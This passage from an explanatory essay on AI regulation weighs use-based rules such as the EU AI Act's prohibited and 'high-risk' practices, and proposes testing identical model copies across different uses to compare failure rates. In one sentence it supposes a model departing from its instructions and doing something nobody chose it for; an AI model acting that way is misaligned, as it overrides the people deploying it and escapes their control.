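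The third approach regulates what people do with AI. The AI Act prohibits some practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses. This makes sense because the same model can be harmless as a recipe assistant and dangerous in charge of a power station. It also leaves alone the many people who use powerful models for low-risk tasks. This approach works badly when the harm comes from a use that looked acceptable, as in the July 2026 incident, where a government institute was testing models for safety. Criminals also won't register their uses, and a model that departs from its instructions may do something nobody chose to use it for.

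The evidence for use-based rules should be the easiest to collect. Researchers who compare dogs in different homes can never be sure whether the home or the dog made the difference. With AI, they can put identical copies of one model into customer service, programming and security testing, give each the same permissions, and count the failures. If the failure rates differ widely, a rule about uses could reduce failures. If the same fault appears at about the same rate in every use, such a rule would not fix it.
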